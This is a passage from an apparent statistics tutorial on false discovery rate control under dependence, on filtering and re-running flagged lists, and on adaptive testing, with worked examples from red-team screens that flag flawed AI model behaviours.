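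Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction divides α by the harmonic sum, which for 5,000 probes means running BH at 0.011 instead of 0.1. In the earlier screen with 50 responses per probe, a lone flaw then needs seven bad responses to be flagged instead of six. The loss is larger when there are many flaws. If 80 behaviours each have a bad-response rate of 10%, BH at 0.1 usually flags everything with five or more bad responses and finds about 46 of the 80. The corrected rule usually requires six and finds about 31.

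The step-down version of BH needs a smaller correction for dependence than the usual step-up version. For 5,000 tests, Guo and Bhaskara Rao's bound gives it a worst-case factor of 6.9 instead of 9.1. In a trial of a blood-pressure drug with eight hypotheses, their corrected step-down rule rejected four at level 0.05, while the Benjamini-Yekutieli rule rejected two and uncorrected BH would have rejected five. Hankin and Bartroff (2024), in *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence*, found that the proof of the step-down bound relied on an unstated assumption beyond the p-values being valid, and removed that assumption.

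### Reshaped critical values

For a step-up rule with any non-decreasing critical values, Guo and Bhaskara Rao's bound under arbitrary dependence is

FDR ≤ m0 × Σ (t_j − t_(j−1))/j, summed over j from 1 to m, with t_0 = 0.

The bound is proportional to the critical values, so a team can bring any rule's bound down to α by dividing all its critical values by the same number. For 1,000 probes and α = 0.1, that number is 7.5 for BH, 11.5 for Rule B (lenient after 50 flags) and 14.6 for Rule A (always flag p-values up to 0.001). For a fixed cut-off of 0.01 it is 100, which lowers the cut-off to 0.0001, the same as Bonferroni's.

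Blanchard and Roquain turn this around and start from the error the team is willing to spend. The team chooses weights ν(1), …, ν(m) that sum to 1 and sets

t_k = (α/m) × (1ν(1) + 2ν(2) + … + kν(k)).

Each term in the bound above is then αν(j)/m, so the FDR is at most αm0/m under any dependence. The weights work like a prior guess at how long the list will be. The table shows the resulting critical values for 5,000 probes as a percentage of BH's.

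| Weights | Rank 1 | Rank 10 | Rank 100 | Rank 1,000 | Rank 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on rank 1 (Bonferroni) | 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Proportional to 1/k (Benjamini-Yekutieli) | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Proportional to 1/k up to rank 100, then 0 | 19% | 19% | 19% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Equal | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Proportional to k | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.03% | 2.7% | 67% |

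No choice of weights gives the highest threshold at every rank, and none gives a higher threshold than BH at any rank. But a team that expects at most 100 flags can do much better than the standard correction. In the example with 80 flaws, weights that stop at rank 100 nearly always let the rule flag everything with five or more bad responses, so it finds about 46 flaws, the same as uncorrected BH. The team has to fix the weights before it sees the p-values.

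Reshaping also gives the most general guarantee for a custom procedure. It covers any rule whose flagged p-values are all at most t_R, where R is the number flagged, even if raising a p-value can lengthen the list. Blanchard and Roquain still expect practitioners to keep using plain BH where they cannot check its conditions. If a team knows which probes share a template, it can use that knowledge instead of assuming worst-case dependence between every pair. *Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model* develops rules for a known graph of dependent p-values. E-values, covered in a later section, avoid the harmonic factor.

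### The two-sided conjecture

The distributions that reach the harmonic bound look nothing like ordinary test statistics, so statisticians hoped that BH would be safe for correlated Gaussian test statistics. The important open case was two-sided tests, which a team uses when it compares a model's average scores with a reference model's and cares about changes in both directions.

PRDS does not settle this case. A two-sided p-value depends only on the absolute value of the statistic, so it is small when the statistic is either very high or very low. If two statistics are positively correlated, the second tends to be higher when the first is very high and lower when the first is very low. We can't tell which applies from a small first p-value alone.

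Simulations and partial proofs from 2006 onwards suggested that BH controls the FDR here for every correlation matrix. Benjamini's 2010 review called the evidence convincing but noted that a full proof was missing. *Dependence-Aware False Discovery Rate Control in Two-Sided Gaussian Mean Testing* (Ghosh and Sarkar, November 2025) still described the question as open and offered modified rules with a proven guarantee. These rules transform the p-values and adjust the critical values using a known correlation matrix.

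*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, July 2026) disproved the conjecture. GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, found the proof in about 90 minutes. Dobriban gave it only the definition of BH and asked it to prove or disprove the conjecture, then checked the argument.

The counterexample has three blocks of tests, all driven by one shared standard normal factor Z plus independent noise. Each statistic has variance 1.

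| Block | Share of tests | Mean | Effect of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| True nulls | 96% | 0 | +0.3Z |
| Moderate effects | 1% | 2.4 | −0.3Z |
| Strong effects | 3% | 4.4 | −0.72Z |

At α = 0.01, independent tests would have an FDR of 0.0096. In this model, the FDR exceeds 0.0104 once there are enough tests. The tests are independent for a fixed value of Z, so the proof can bound the false discovery proportion separately for each value and then average. It divides the range of Z from −5 to 5 into 1,000 intervals and checks the inequalities on each by computer, using arithmetic that tracks every rounding error.

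Because two-sided p-values ignore signs, we can flip the signs of both groups of real effects without changing any p-value. All the correlations are then positive and the real effects are negative. For example, suppose a team compares a new model with its predecessor, and most behaviours are unchanged but a few have improved a great deal. If the judge is harsh on the new model's prompts, unchanged behaviours look worse than before and the real improvements look smaller, so false differences appear when the real ones are harder to detect.

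Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, calculated how much each range of Z adds to the FDR. BH is conservative for the 94% of Z values below 1.5, which add 0.0078, compared with 0.0090 under independence. The other 6% add 0.0024 with 20,000 tests and 0.0038 in the limit, compared with 0.0006 under independence. At Z = 3, for example, the strong effects centre on 2.24 instead of 4.4, while the nulls centre on 0.9. The real effects then no longer keep the cut-off lenient, and most of what BH still flags is false.

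The excess is only a few per cent of α and comes from rare values of Z, which helps explain why the problem went undetected in simulations for so long. Dobriban's simulation had to sample the whole range of Z evenly to estimate the excess efficiently.

### How large the excess can be

One example at α = 0.01 does not show whether the failure is always this small. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, showed that BH fails at every level between 0 and 1, for both one-sided and two-sided Gaussian tests. The table gives lower bounds on the worst-case FDR. With enough tests, Gaussian models have an FDR arbitrarily close to these bounds.

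| α | Two-sided: FDR at least | Ratio to α | One-sided: FDR at least | Ratio to α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0136 | 1.36 | 0.0183 | 1.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.0629 | 1.26 | 0.0810 | 1.62 |
| 0.10 | 0.1209 | 1.21 | 0.1516 | 1.52 |
| 0.20 | 0.2314 | 1.16 | 0.2796 | 1.40 |

One-sided tests are the safer choice when a team can rule out negative correlations, because PRDS then holds, even though the one-sided figures are higher. Lei's one-sided example depends on true nulls that are positively correlated with one another and negatively correlated with the real effects. In the two-sided example, all correlations are positive.

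Lei's two-sided construction also produces mostly ordinary runs and a few very bad ones. At α = 0.1 and with very many tests, the false discovery proportion is about 0.1 in 84% of runs, but every flag is false in about 0.7% of runs. In the remaining runs, the proportion rises as the shared factor becomes more extreme.

As α shrinks, the ratio of the worst-case FDR to α grows without limit, so no constant multiple of α can bound the FDR. For small α, the lower bound on the worst-case FDR is roughly α√(log(1/α)) divided by √π for one-sided tests and by 2√π for two-sided ones, where log is the natural logarithm. The ratio grows very slowly, from 1.83 at α = 0.01 to about 2.7 at α = 10⁻⁶ for one-sided tests. Lei proved that these rates are exact when a single common factor causes all the correlation, and conjectures that they are exact for every Gaussian correlation matrix. Neither Lei nor GPT-5.6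 Sol managed to disprove the conjecture.

### Bounds that look only at the true nulls

A team needs upper bounds on the FDR to know what it can still guarantee when its probes are correlated. The most useful ones rest on *The FDR-Linking Theorem* (Su, 2018), which bounds the FDR using only the joint behaviour of the true nulls, however the real flaws behave. This suits a flaw screen because a team can study how its probes behave on a model it believes to be sound, but knows little about flaws it has not found.

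Suppose at least a share x of the R flags are false, so that the number of false flags V is at least xR. All V of those p-values are at most αR/m, which is at most αV/(xm). So if the team ran BH on the true nulls alone at level αm0/(xm), it would flag at least one of them. The chance that the false discovery proportion reaches x is therefore no higher than the chance of any false alarm in that smaller problem. Averaging over x gives a bound on the FDR. This argument assumes only that the rule is self-consistent, so the theorem covers every self-consistent rule.

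If the true nulls are positively dependent among themselves, with no condition on the flaws, the result is

FDR ≤ α + α log(1/α).

At α = 0.1 this bound is 0.33. Running BH at about 0.02 lowers it to 0.1, for any number of tests. Su also showed that the logarithm in the bound is unavoidable under this assumption, even with independent nulls, if the flaws' p-values can depend on the smallest null p-value, as in the two-probe example above.

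In November 2026, Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, extended this to true nulls with any Gaussian correlation. With u = eαm0/m for two-sided tests, or twice that for one-sided tests, and u below 1,

FDR ≤ u(1 + log(1/u)).

Wei's bound requires only the true nulls to be jointly Gaussian. It shows that a low enough α always makes the FDR small, regardless of the number of tests, which settles a question Su had raised. But to guarantee an FDR of 0.1 this way when nearly all behaviours are sound, a team would have to run two-sided BH at about 0.0075, which is stricter than the 0.011 that the harmonic factor requires for 5,000 probes. Wei's bound allows a higher level than the harmonic factor only beyond roughly 330,000 two-sided tests.

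Wei also confirmed Lei's rates when a fixed number of common factors, instead of one, produce the correlation. This supports Lei's conjecture but doesn't prove it for every correlation matrix. A small example in Wei's paper shows that a stricter level does not by itself keep the FDR below α. The example has 199 true nulls with pairwise correlations of 0.09 and one strong effect whose correlation with each null is −0.3. At α = 0.05, the FDR is slightly below α for both one-sided and two-sided tests. At α = 0.005, it is 1.1% above α for one-sided tests and 0.3% above for two-sided tests.

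*A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure* (Shang and Guo, 2026) assumes that correlation fades with the distance between tests in some ordering. This is a natural assumption for tests along a genome, but it fails when all probes share a judge. Even where it holds, the paper's factor is only slightly smaller than the harmonic one for most screens. In one of its two-sided settings, neighbouring tests have a correlation of at most about 0.06 and tests 100 places apart at most 0.005. With 10,000 tests and α = 0.1, the paper's factor is 9.73 and the harmonic factor is 9.79. With 100 million tests the difference matters, because the harmonic factor is 19 and the paper's has not grown.

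### Where the worst case moves

With independent probes, BH's FDR is highest when the model has no flaws. *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (Lyu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with eight correlated tests in which this is not true.

At α = 0.1, BH's critical values for eight tests run from 0.0125 to 0.1 in steps of 0.0125. Three true nulls share a p-value U, and three others share 1 − U. The two flaws normally have p-values of 0.0625, the fifth critical value. The first flaw's p-value rises to 1 when U is at most 0.0375, and the second's rises to 1 when 1 − U is at most 0.0375.

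If U is at most 0.0375, BH flags three true nulls and nothing else. If U is between 0.0375 and 0.0625, it flags the same three nulls and both flaws, so 60% of the list is false. The other end of the range mirrors this one. The FDR is therefore

2 × (0.0375 + 0.025 × 0.6) = 0.105.

If all eight tests were true nulls, split evenly between U and 1 − U, the FDR would be exactly 0.1. Lyu and Wang prove that for small α, this mix of true nulls and real flaws has a higher FDR than any Gaussian configuration of eight true nulls. Simulating a flawless model would reveal BH's worst case if the probes were independent, but can therefore miss it when they are correlated.

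The flaws in this example are contrived, and the excess is modest. If the true nulls all follow a single factor up to sign, as here, and each flaw's p-value moves in only one direction as its underlying statistic increases, the FDR never exceeds 1.134α for any number of tests and any α below 0.5. Lyu and Wang also show that for a flawless model in which no correlation is positive, BH at 0.05 gives a false alarm with probability at most 0.0515.

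### Why the average holds up and single runs do not

All of these worst cases require flaws that fade at the wrong moment. Sun asks why BH's average error is so stable on ordinary correlated data, and starts from an identity that holds for any dependence. BH flags R behaviours at the cut-off τ = αR/m. If a share G of the true nulls have p-values at or below τ, then V = m0G, and so

FDP = (αm0/m) × (G/τ).

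The ratio G/τ compares the number of nulls that fell below the cut-off with the number expected. Suppose BH flags 100 of 5,000 behaviours, so that τ = 0.002, and 4,900 behaviours are sound. About ten sound behaviours should fall below the cut-off, making the list 10% false. If correlated noise puts 30 there, the list is 30% false, but one cannot tell this from the list alone.

If the null p-values are uniform, G/τ averages exactly 1 for any cut-off fixed in advance, however the p-values are correlated. Correlation can therefore change the FDR only by linking this ratio to the cut-off chosen from the data. In ordinary data the link is weak and mostly helpful, because noise that pushes more nulls to extreme values also lengthens the list and loosens the cut-off, and G/τ exceeds 1 by less at a looser cut-off.

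The identity is specific to BH, but the same count works for any step-up rule. The false discovery proportion is then m0 × (t_R/R) × (G/t_R), where G is now the share of true nulls with p-values at or below t_R. The first ratio is the t_k/k that decided the worst case for independent probes, taken at k = R, and the second depends on chance in the particular run.

Sun simulated 10,000 two-sided tests at α = 0.1 with 90% true nulls. If the tests were independent, the FDR would be 0.09. The table gives the strength of correlation as the root mean square of the correlations between pairs of nulls.

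| Root-mean-square correlation | Mean FDP | Standard deviation of FDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.011 |
| 0.07 | 0.089 | 0.038 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.052 |
| 0.14 | 0.089 | 0.073 |

A correlation of 0.1 typically changes the mean by about 1%, while the standard deviation is about 60% of the mean. The theory behind these figures assumes weak correlation and a list that contains a fixed fraction of all tests, so it doesn't cover screens with only a handful of flaws. Most simulations also place the real effects at random, which rules out the alignment that Dobriban's example depends on. Whether such alignment occurs in practice is still an open question.

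Real data can be far more correlated. Sun built 1,000 data sets with noise from human liver samples, where the root-mean-square correlation between genes was about 0.28. BH at 0.1 had a mean FDP of 0.08, below the target. But the share of discoveries that were false averaged 27% in the worst fifth of the data sets and 1.5% in the best fifth. On a leukaemia data set with 7,128 genes, BH at 0.1 makes 1,579 discoveries, and Sun estimates that 54% of them are false.

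That estimate comes from cashr, a program that estimates G/τ for a given data set by fitting the shape of the correlated noise. On the 1,000 liver data sets, its estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the true FDP, though they were usually too high. A red team whose test statistics are roughly Gaussian could use the same idea to warn when the FDP may be high.

### What one screening run can promise

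An FDR guarantee may provide little information about a single run. In the earlier example of a flawless model whose probes all share one p-value, BH at 0.1 meets the guarantee by flagging nothing in 90% of runs and everything in the other 10%.

A team that will act on a single list may therefore prefer to limit the chance that the false discovery proportion reaches some value x. Statisticians call this controlling FDP exceedance. Markov's inequality, as in the first section, gives the loose bound FDR/x. Su's argument can do better, because it bounds the exceedance directly. For two-sided tests with jointly Gaussian nulls, Wei obtains

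P(FDP ≥ x) ≤ eαm0/(mx),

and twice that for one-sided tests. Wei states this for BH, but the proof needs only self-consistency.

The table gives the level at which to run a rule on 5,000 probes, cautiously assuming that nearly all behaviours are sound. Levels in the third column keep the FDR at or below 0.1. Those in the fourth leave at most a 5% chance that a fifth or more of the list are false discoveries.

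| Assumption | Rules covered | Level for FDR ≤ 0.1 | Level for exceedance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence or PRDS | Self-consistent rules whose list never grows when a p-value rises | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Positive dependence among true nulls only | All self-consistent rules | 0.020 | 0.01 |
| Jointly Gaussian true nulls, two-sided tests | All self-consistent rules | 0.011 | 0.0037 |
| Jointly Gaussian true nulls, one-sided tests | All self-consistent rules | 0.011 | 0.0018 |
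| None | All self-consistent rules | 0.011 | 0.0011 |

In the third column, the two Gaussian rows use the harmonic factor, which is better than Wei's bound at this size. For exceedance, Wei's bound allows a level more than three times as high as the harmonic factor does for two-sided tests. Counts of rare bad responses are far from Gaussian, so these rows suit average scores over many responses better than the 50-response screen.

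The other Gaussian results are about BH alone. Dobriban's and Lei's examples do not show that a step-down rule fails in the same models, and Shang and Guo's factor and Sun's expansion do not automatically apply to other critical values. Rules A and B are not self-consistent at level α, so no row of the table covers them as they stand. A team using such a rule on correlated probes can shrink its critical values with Guo and Bhaskara Rao's bound, or simulate the correlation it expects, as a later section explains.

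## Filtering, merging and re-running after the threshold is applied

The BH guarantee covers the flagged list exactly as the rule produced it. Most teams then merge similar entries, drop minor ones, report each category separately, or run the screen again if the list is short. Any of these changes can raise the share of false entries, because it may remove a larger fraction of the real flaws than of the false alarms.

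Dropping entries from a list cannot add a false discovery, so it cannot raise the familywise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false discovery. A team can therefore drop whatever it likes from a Bonferroni list, as Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018) point out in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*. An FDR guarantee of 10% limits only the expected share of false entries, and dropping true discoveries can raise that share above 10%.

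### Merging duplicates

Suppose BH at α = 0.1 flags 100 of 5,000 probes, and 90 of the flags are real. Those 90 are different prompts that trigger only three defects between them, while the 10 false alarms have nothing in common. Merging the flags that share a defect leaves 13 entries, 10 of which (77%) are false.

The original list counted each defect about 30 times, and every repeat loosened the cut-off for everything else. False alarms caused by sampling noise rarely resemble one another, so merging mostly combines true findings and usually raises the proportion that are false. However, a shared error, such as a judge that misreads one kind of prompt, can produce similar false alarms that merge too.

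Filtering can also raise the share of false flags when behaviours form a hierarchy and the team keeps only the most specific flags. A screen might test "gives wrong medical advice" and, below it, "gives wrong doses for children". If both are flagged, the filter drops the general entry as redundant. Because null hypotheses are more often true for specific behaviours, this tends to discard real findings. In a small example by Katsevich and colleagues, the filter cuts six flags to three, and the false share rises from 1/6 to 1/3.

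### Splitting the screen into categories

Some teams run BH separately for each category, such as privacy, medical advice and weapons. Suppose a team tests 20 categories on a model with no flaws. Each run at α = 0.1 has a 10% chance of flagging something, so with independent probes, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The FDR of the pooled list is also 88%, because any flag on a model with no flaws is false.

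The number of false flags is still small. A large sound category yields about 0.12 false flags on average, so 20 such categories yield about 2.5. Those 2.5 hardly matter if other categories contribute 100 real flaws, but they make up most of the list for a good model, which has few real flaws.

Running BH on each of the 20 categories at α/20 keeps the pooled list's FDR at or below α, because the pooled FDR cannot exceed the sum of the separate FDRs. But if the categories are equally large, a single BH run on the whole screen at α flags everything the separate runs flag and often more. Separate runs make sense only if the team wants a guarantee for each category.

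A single run on the whole screen gives no such guarantee. Suppose a team compares a new model with its predecessor using two-sided tests, and BH flags 90 real improvements and 10 false differences. If five of the false differences fall in each direction, about 5% of the listed improvements are false, and so are all five of the listed regressions. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) describes this problem in brain imaging, where the error rate in one direction can approach 100%. A team that wants to report regressions should test for them separately, with one-sided p-values.

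Dropping unpromising probes before running BH is worse. *Confidence envelopes for the false discoveries with heterogeneous data* (Périer, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million tests from which an analyst passes only the thousand smallest p-values to BH. If every null is true, the largest of these is about 0.001. BH is then applied as if there were only a thousand tests, so its last critical value at α = 0.1 is 0.1, and it flags all thousand.

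### Severity cut-offs

Biologists often plot each gene's significance against its estimated effect in a volcano plot and keep only the genes that score high on both. Red teams do the same when they drop flagged behaviours whose observed rate of bad responses is low.

Ebrahimpoor and Goeman (2021) explain in *Inflated false discovery rate due to volcano plots* why filtering discoveries by estimated effect size can raise the false discovery rate. An estimate can be large because the true effect is large or because the measurement is noisy. Selecting large estimates therefore also selects the noisiest measurements, which may include more than their share of false alarms.

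In a flaw screen, the probes with the fewest responses give the noisiest measurements. Suppose a screen has 4,500 quick probes with 50 responses each, all on sound behaviours with a bad-response rate of exactly 1%. Another 500 probes target suspected weaknesses and have 200 responses each, and 100 of them test flaws with a bad-response rate of 7%. BH at α = 0.1 flags quick probes with at least four bad responses and longer probes with at least eight. It flags about 105 probes in total, 7% of them falsely.

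The team now keeps only behaviours with an observed rate of at least 8%. Four bad responses in 50 is exactly 8%, so all seven or so false flags from the quick probes stay. A longer probe needs 16 bad responses to reach 8%, and only about 33 of the 97 flagged flaws have that many. False flags make up 18% of the shortened list, and the real flaws on it look worse than they are.

Ebrahimpoor and Goeman found larger errors in simulations with 20,000 genes and BH at 0.05. In the worst setting, the significant gene with the largest estimated effect was a false discovery 77% of the time. The problem was most severe when unaffected genes had noisier measurements than affected ones. It also occurred when noise and true effects were unrelated, because most genes, including most of the noisy ones, were unaffected.

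They then checked real data from children with *Shigella* infections and healthy children. They repeatedly analysed six children from each group and used the other 37 to decide which genes were truly affected. In one split, BH flagged 546 genes and an effect-size cut-off left 420. About 17% of those 420 were false discoveries, against a nominal 4.5%.

If every probe has the same number of responses and the same tolerated rate, a severity cut-off doesn't cause this problem, because the behaviours with the highest observed rates also have the smallest p-values. Otherwise, the team should include severity in the null hypothesis. For example, if it cares only about flaws that affect more than 8% of responses, it can test against a tolerated rate of 8%, and the p-values will account for the noise.

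### Keeping only the top of the list

A team with time to investigate five flags will naturally take the five smallest p-values. This is usually safe. Zeisel, Zuk and Domany (2009), in *FDR control with adaptive procedures and FDR monotonicity*, prove that the shorter of two lists has the lower FDR under three conditions:

- The p-values are independent.
- Both lists consist of the smallest p-values, and one is never longer than the other.
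- The probability density of a real flaw's p-value never increases as the p-value grows.

Under these conditions, a smaller p-value is at least as likely as a larger one to belong to a real flaw, so cutting the entries with the largest p-values removes the least reliable ones.

Keeping only the top entries of a list can raise the FDR even when flaws tend to have smaller p-values than true nulls. Zeisel, Zuk and Domany give an example with one true null and two flaws, whose p-values are almost always exactly some small number ε. The null's p-value is below ε with probability ε, and it then usually ranks first. When it does, the proportion of false discoveries is 1 in a list of one and 1/2 in a list of two. Cutting the list from two entries to one therefore roughly doubles the FDR, from ε/2 to ε.

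Some tests have a smallest possible p-value. A permutation test with 999 shuffles, for example, can't give a p-value below 0.001, however blatant the flaw. If a team mixes such tests with tests that don't have this limit, its most obvious flaws can rank below false alarms.

### Changing α or running the screen again

Re-running BH at 0.1 because it flagged almost nothing at 0.05 is a typical way to lose the guarantee, according to *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026). For a flawless model with independent probes, BH at level α flags something with probability α. A team that starts at 0.05 and moves to 0.1, 0.2 and finally 0.5, stopping once something is flagged, will therefore report a false list half the time.

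Reporting the final α does not repair this. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, propose a standard for levels chosen afterwards: the FDP divided by the reported α should average at most 1. For the team above, the average is

0.05/0.05 + 0.05/0.1 + 0.1/0.2 + 0.3/0.5 = 2.6.

If the team could instead pick the exact level at which the first flag appears, the average would be infinite. Some methods based on e-values meet the standard, provided the e-values don't depend on α.

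Re-running the whole screen on new responses until it flags something also makes false alarms more likely. At α = 0.1, each run on a flawless model has a 10% chance of a false alarm, so seven runs have a 52% chance of at least one. If the team reports only the run that flagged something, readers won't know about the other six. The team should either fix the number of runs in advance and compute one p-value per probe from all the responses, or run each of the seven screens at α/7.

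### Building the filter into the rule

If a team knows in advance how it will shorten its list, it can choose the cut-off with the shortened list in mind. Katsevich and colleagues call their method Focused BH. It works as follows:

1. Fix the filter before looking at the p-values.
2. For each observed p-value t, list all behaviours with p-values at or below t, apply the filter, and count the entries that remain.
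3. Estimate the false share as m × t divided by that count.
4. Choose the largest t whose estimate is at most α, and report the filtered list at that cut-off.

Without a filter, Focused BH is the same as ordinary BH. In the merging example, BH's cut-off was 0.002. The estimated false discovery rate at that cut-off is 5,000 × 0.002 / 13, or 77%, so it cannot be used under Focused BH. If the three defects are obvious and nothing else has a very small p-value, the cut-off drops to 0.1 × 3/5,000 = 0.00006. On average, about 0.3 sound behaviours fall below it. With 50 responses per probe, a behaviour needs six bad responses instead of four to be flagged.

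Focused BH controls the FDR under PRDS (the form of positive dependence that BH requires) if the filter is monotonic, meaning that lowering p-values or adding behaviours to the list never leaves fewer entries after filtering. Merging by a fixed assignment of probes to defects is monotonic, because adding probes to the list can't reduce the number of defects. Grouping all 5,000 prompts before the screen gives a fixed assignment, but asking a language model to group the flagged results afterwards does not.

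Keeping only the most specific flags is monotonic if each behaviour has at most one parent category. If a behaviour can have two parents, the filter may not be monotonic, because flagging that behaviour can replace two entries with one. For independent p-values, the guarantee still holds for any filter that depends only on which behaviours are on the list.

Under PRDS with a monotonic filter, the unfiltered list at the chosen cut-off also has an FDR of at most α. A team can therefore publish the merged list and give engineers the full set of prompts behind it. However, the cut-off is never more lenient than BH's. Step 3 assumes that the filter removes no false alarms, so the method can be stricter than necessary.

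Ebrahimpoor and Goeman note that severity filters do not meet the conditions of the proof. In their simulations with a fixed effect-size threshold, the method's estimate was usually a little too high, which is the safe direction. The estimate could be too low when they kept a fixed number of the largest effects.

### Testing root causes instead of prompts

Another repair is to make each suspected root cause a single hypothesis from the start. The null hypothesis for a group of prompts is then that none of them reveals a flaw. To test it, the team can combine the group's n p-values with Simes's method, which takes the smallest value of

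n × (i-th smallest p-value) / i, for i from 1 to n.

The team then applies BH to the combined p-values, where m is now the number of groups. Katsevich and colleagues prove that this controls the FDR if the original p-values satisfy PRDS.

With 5,000 prompts in 500 groups of ten, BH's first critical value is 0.1/500 = 0.0002. One prompt with a p-value of 0.00002 is enough to flag its group, as are five prompts with p-values of 0.0001. BH would apply the same thresholds to one or five flags among 5,000 separate prompts, so a lone defect is no harder to find. But the cut-off now loosens with each additional flagged group instead of each additional flagged prompt, so a defect that shows up in all ten prompts of its group counts only once.

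A flagged group contains at least one flawed behaviour, but the test does not identify which one. The team could instead pool a group's responses and test its overall rate. Pooling works well for a defect that shows up weakly across all ten prompts, but it can hide one that affects a single prompt.

### Choosing between several valid lists

Sometimes a team cannot fix the filter in advance. Xu and colleagues show how an FDR guarantee can cover a whole collection of lists, from which the team picks one after seeing everything. Their method needs an e-value e_S for every set S of behaviours, which is a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if all of S is sound. A list L belongs to the collection if, for every S,

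e_S ≥ (share of L that lies in S) / α.

One of these sets, S, contains all the sound behaviours and no others, so the share of L that lies in it is the FDP of L. Every list in the collection therefore has an FDP of at most α × e_S, and this bound averages at most α. The highest FDP in the collection also averages at most α, so the FDR is at most α whichever list the team chooses.

BH itself gives the team almost no choice of list. Xu and colleagues find that, with the e-values that reproduce BH, the collection contains only BH's list and the empty one, unless BH flags everything. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) constructs a rule that never flags fewer behaviours than BH and is also valid under PRDS. On one data set with 4,919 hypotheses, it makes 1,856 discoveries at α = 0.1, against BH's 1,728. But the rule only lets the team swap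 entries for others with similar p-values. The team can't change the length of the list, even to go back to BH's shorter one.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli rule, which is valid under any dependence, leaves more room for improvement. The improved version by Xu and colleagues makes 866 discoveries on the same data instead of 779, and the team can choose either list afterwards. Some behaviours may also qualify as one-item lists, and the set of all such behaviours controls the familywise error rate at α. A report could therefore label these as near-certain flaws and the other discoveries as likely ones.

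### Bounds that hold for any list

The most flexible repair is to replace FDR control with a bound on the number of false entries in every possible list at once. The team can then merge, filter and sort as it likes, and use the bound for the final list. *Post hoc inference via joint family-wise error rate control* (2017) builds such bounds from cut-offs c_1, c_2 and so on. These are chosen so that, with probability at least 90%, say, fewer than k true nulls have p-values at or below c_k, for every k at once.

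When that holds, take any list and any k. At most k − 1 of the entries at or below c_k are false, and at worst all the entries above c_k are. The number of false entries is therefore at most

k − 1 + (number of entries with p-values above c_k),

and the team uses the k that gives the smallest bound. If the true nulls are independent or positively dependent, Simes's inequality allows c_k = 0.1k/m. Ebrahimpoor and Goeman use a sharper version that replaces m with h, the largest number of behaviours that could all be sound without Simes's test rejecting that claim.

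For the ten probes from the first section, h is 8, so the cut-offs are 0.0125, 0.025 and so on. The table gives the resulting bounds at 90% confidence.

| List chosen afterwards | Real flaws, at least | False share, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Two smallest p-values | 2 | 0% |
| Three smallest | 2 | 33% |
| BH's five | 2 | 60% |
| Third to fifth smallest | 0 | 100% |
| All ten | 2 | 80% |

If the 90 real flags in the merging example have p-values near 0 and the false flags have p-values spread evenly up to 0.002, the bound is 10% for the full list and 77% for the merged one. The team would therefore have immediately seen the effect of merging.

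The bounds also hold after a severity cut-off. In one gene study in *On agnostic post hoc approaches to false positive control* (2019), BH flagged 163 genes and an effect-size threshold left 151. The bounds cover those 151 genes together, and also the increases and decreases among them separately.

Bounds that allow this much freedom are often wide. For the *Shigella* selection, where 17% of the selected genes were false discoveries, the upper bound was 76%. Ebrahimpoor and Goeman suggest also reporting the bound at 50% confidence as a point estimate. This estimate can be too low, as it was here at 12%. For any list that Focused BH produces at level γ, it is at most 2γ.

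The standard bounds treat null p-values as uniform, which makes them even wider when the p-values come from counts of bad responses. Périer and colleagues derive tighter bounds from the exact distribution of each discrete p-value. A team knows this distribution for binomial probes, even if the probes have different numbers of responses. The tighter bounds require the true nulls to be independent of one another.

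Song and colleagues bound the FDP for conformal p-values, which compare new items with known normal ones. A red team could use these p-values to flag individual responses that look unlike a set of harmless ones. If there are no ties, the joint distribution of the p-values under the null depends only on the numbers of normal and new items. The method simulates this distribution to find a curve that, with the chosen confidence, stays above the share of null p-values below t for all t at once. Multiplying the curve's height at t by the number of new items and dividing by the number flagged at t gives the bound on the FDP.

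Earlier bounds of this kind added the same margin at every cut-off, which made them unnecessarily loose near zero, where most teams set theirs. Song and colleagues can vary the margin to make the bounds tight there. In their tests on drug-target data, the new bounds stayed above the true FDP and were much closer to it than the older ones. A team can choose α or the length of the list afterwards, but the bounds cover lists of the smallest p-values, not lists that someone has merged or filtered by severity.

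If the bound for a short list is too wide to be useful, the team can often retest the list with relatively few new responses. Collecting 50 for each of the 13 merged entries takes 650 responses, compared with 250,000 in the original screen. The new p-values do not depend on how the team made the list, so the team can apply BH to the 13 entries as a complete screen. At α = 0.1, an entry is flagged again if it has at least four bad responses, or if it has three and at least one other entry has three or more. A sound behaviour with a bad-response rate of 1% produces three or more only 1.4% of the time, so most likely none of the ten false entries would be flagged again.

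## Searching for flaws adaptively with e-values

Every rule so far starts from a fixed list of m probes, each with a fixed number of responses. An automated red-teamer, usually a language model, fixes neither in advance. It uses earlier results to choose what to test next, collects more responses on promising leads and drops the rest. Its fortieth hypothesis may depend on what it found while testing the twelfth.

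BH has no guarantee for this kind of search. The number of responses behind each p-value depends on the earlier responses, and Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value as data arrive will eventually reject a true null hypothesis. The search also creates dependence between the probes that nobody can specify, and the number of hypotheses depends on how the search goes. The harmonic factor for p-values covers unknown dependence, but it doesn't make the p-values valid.

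### Evidence as a bet

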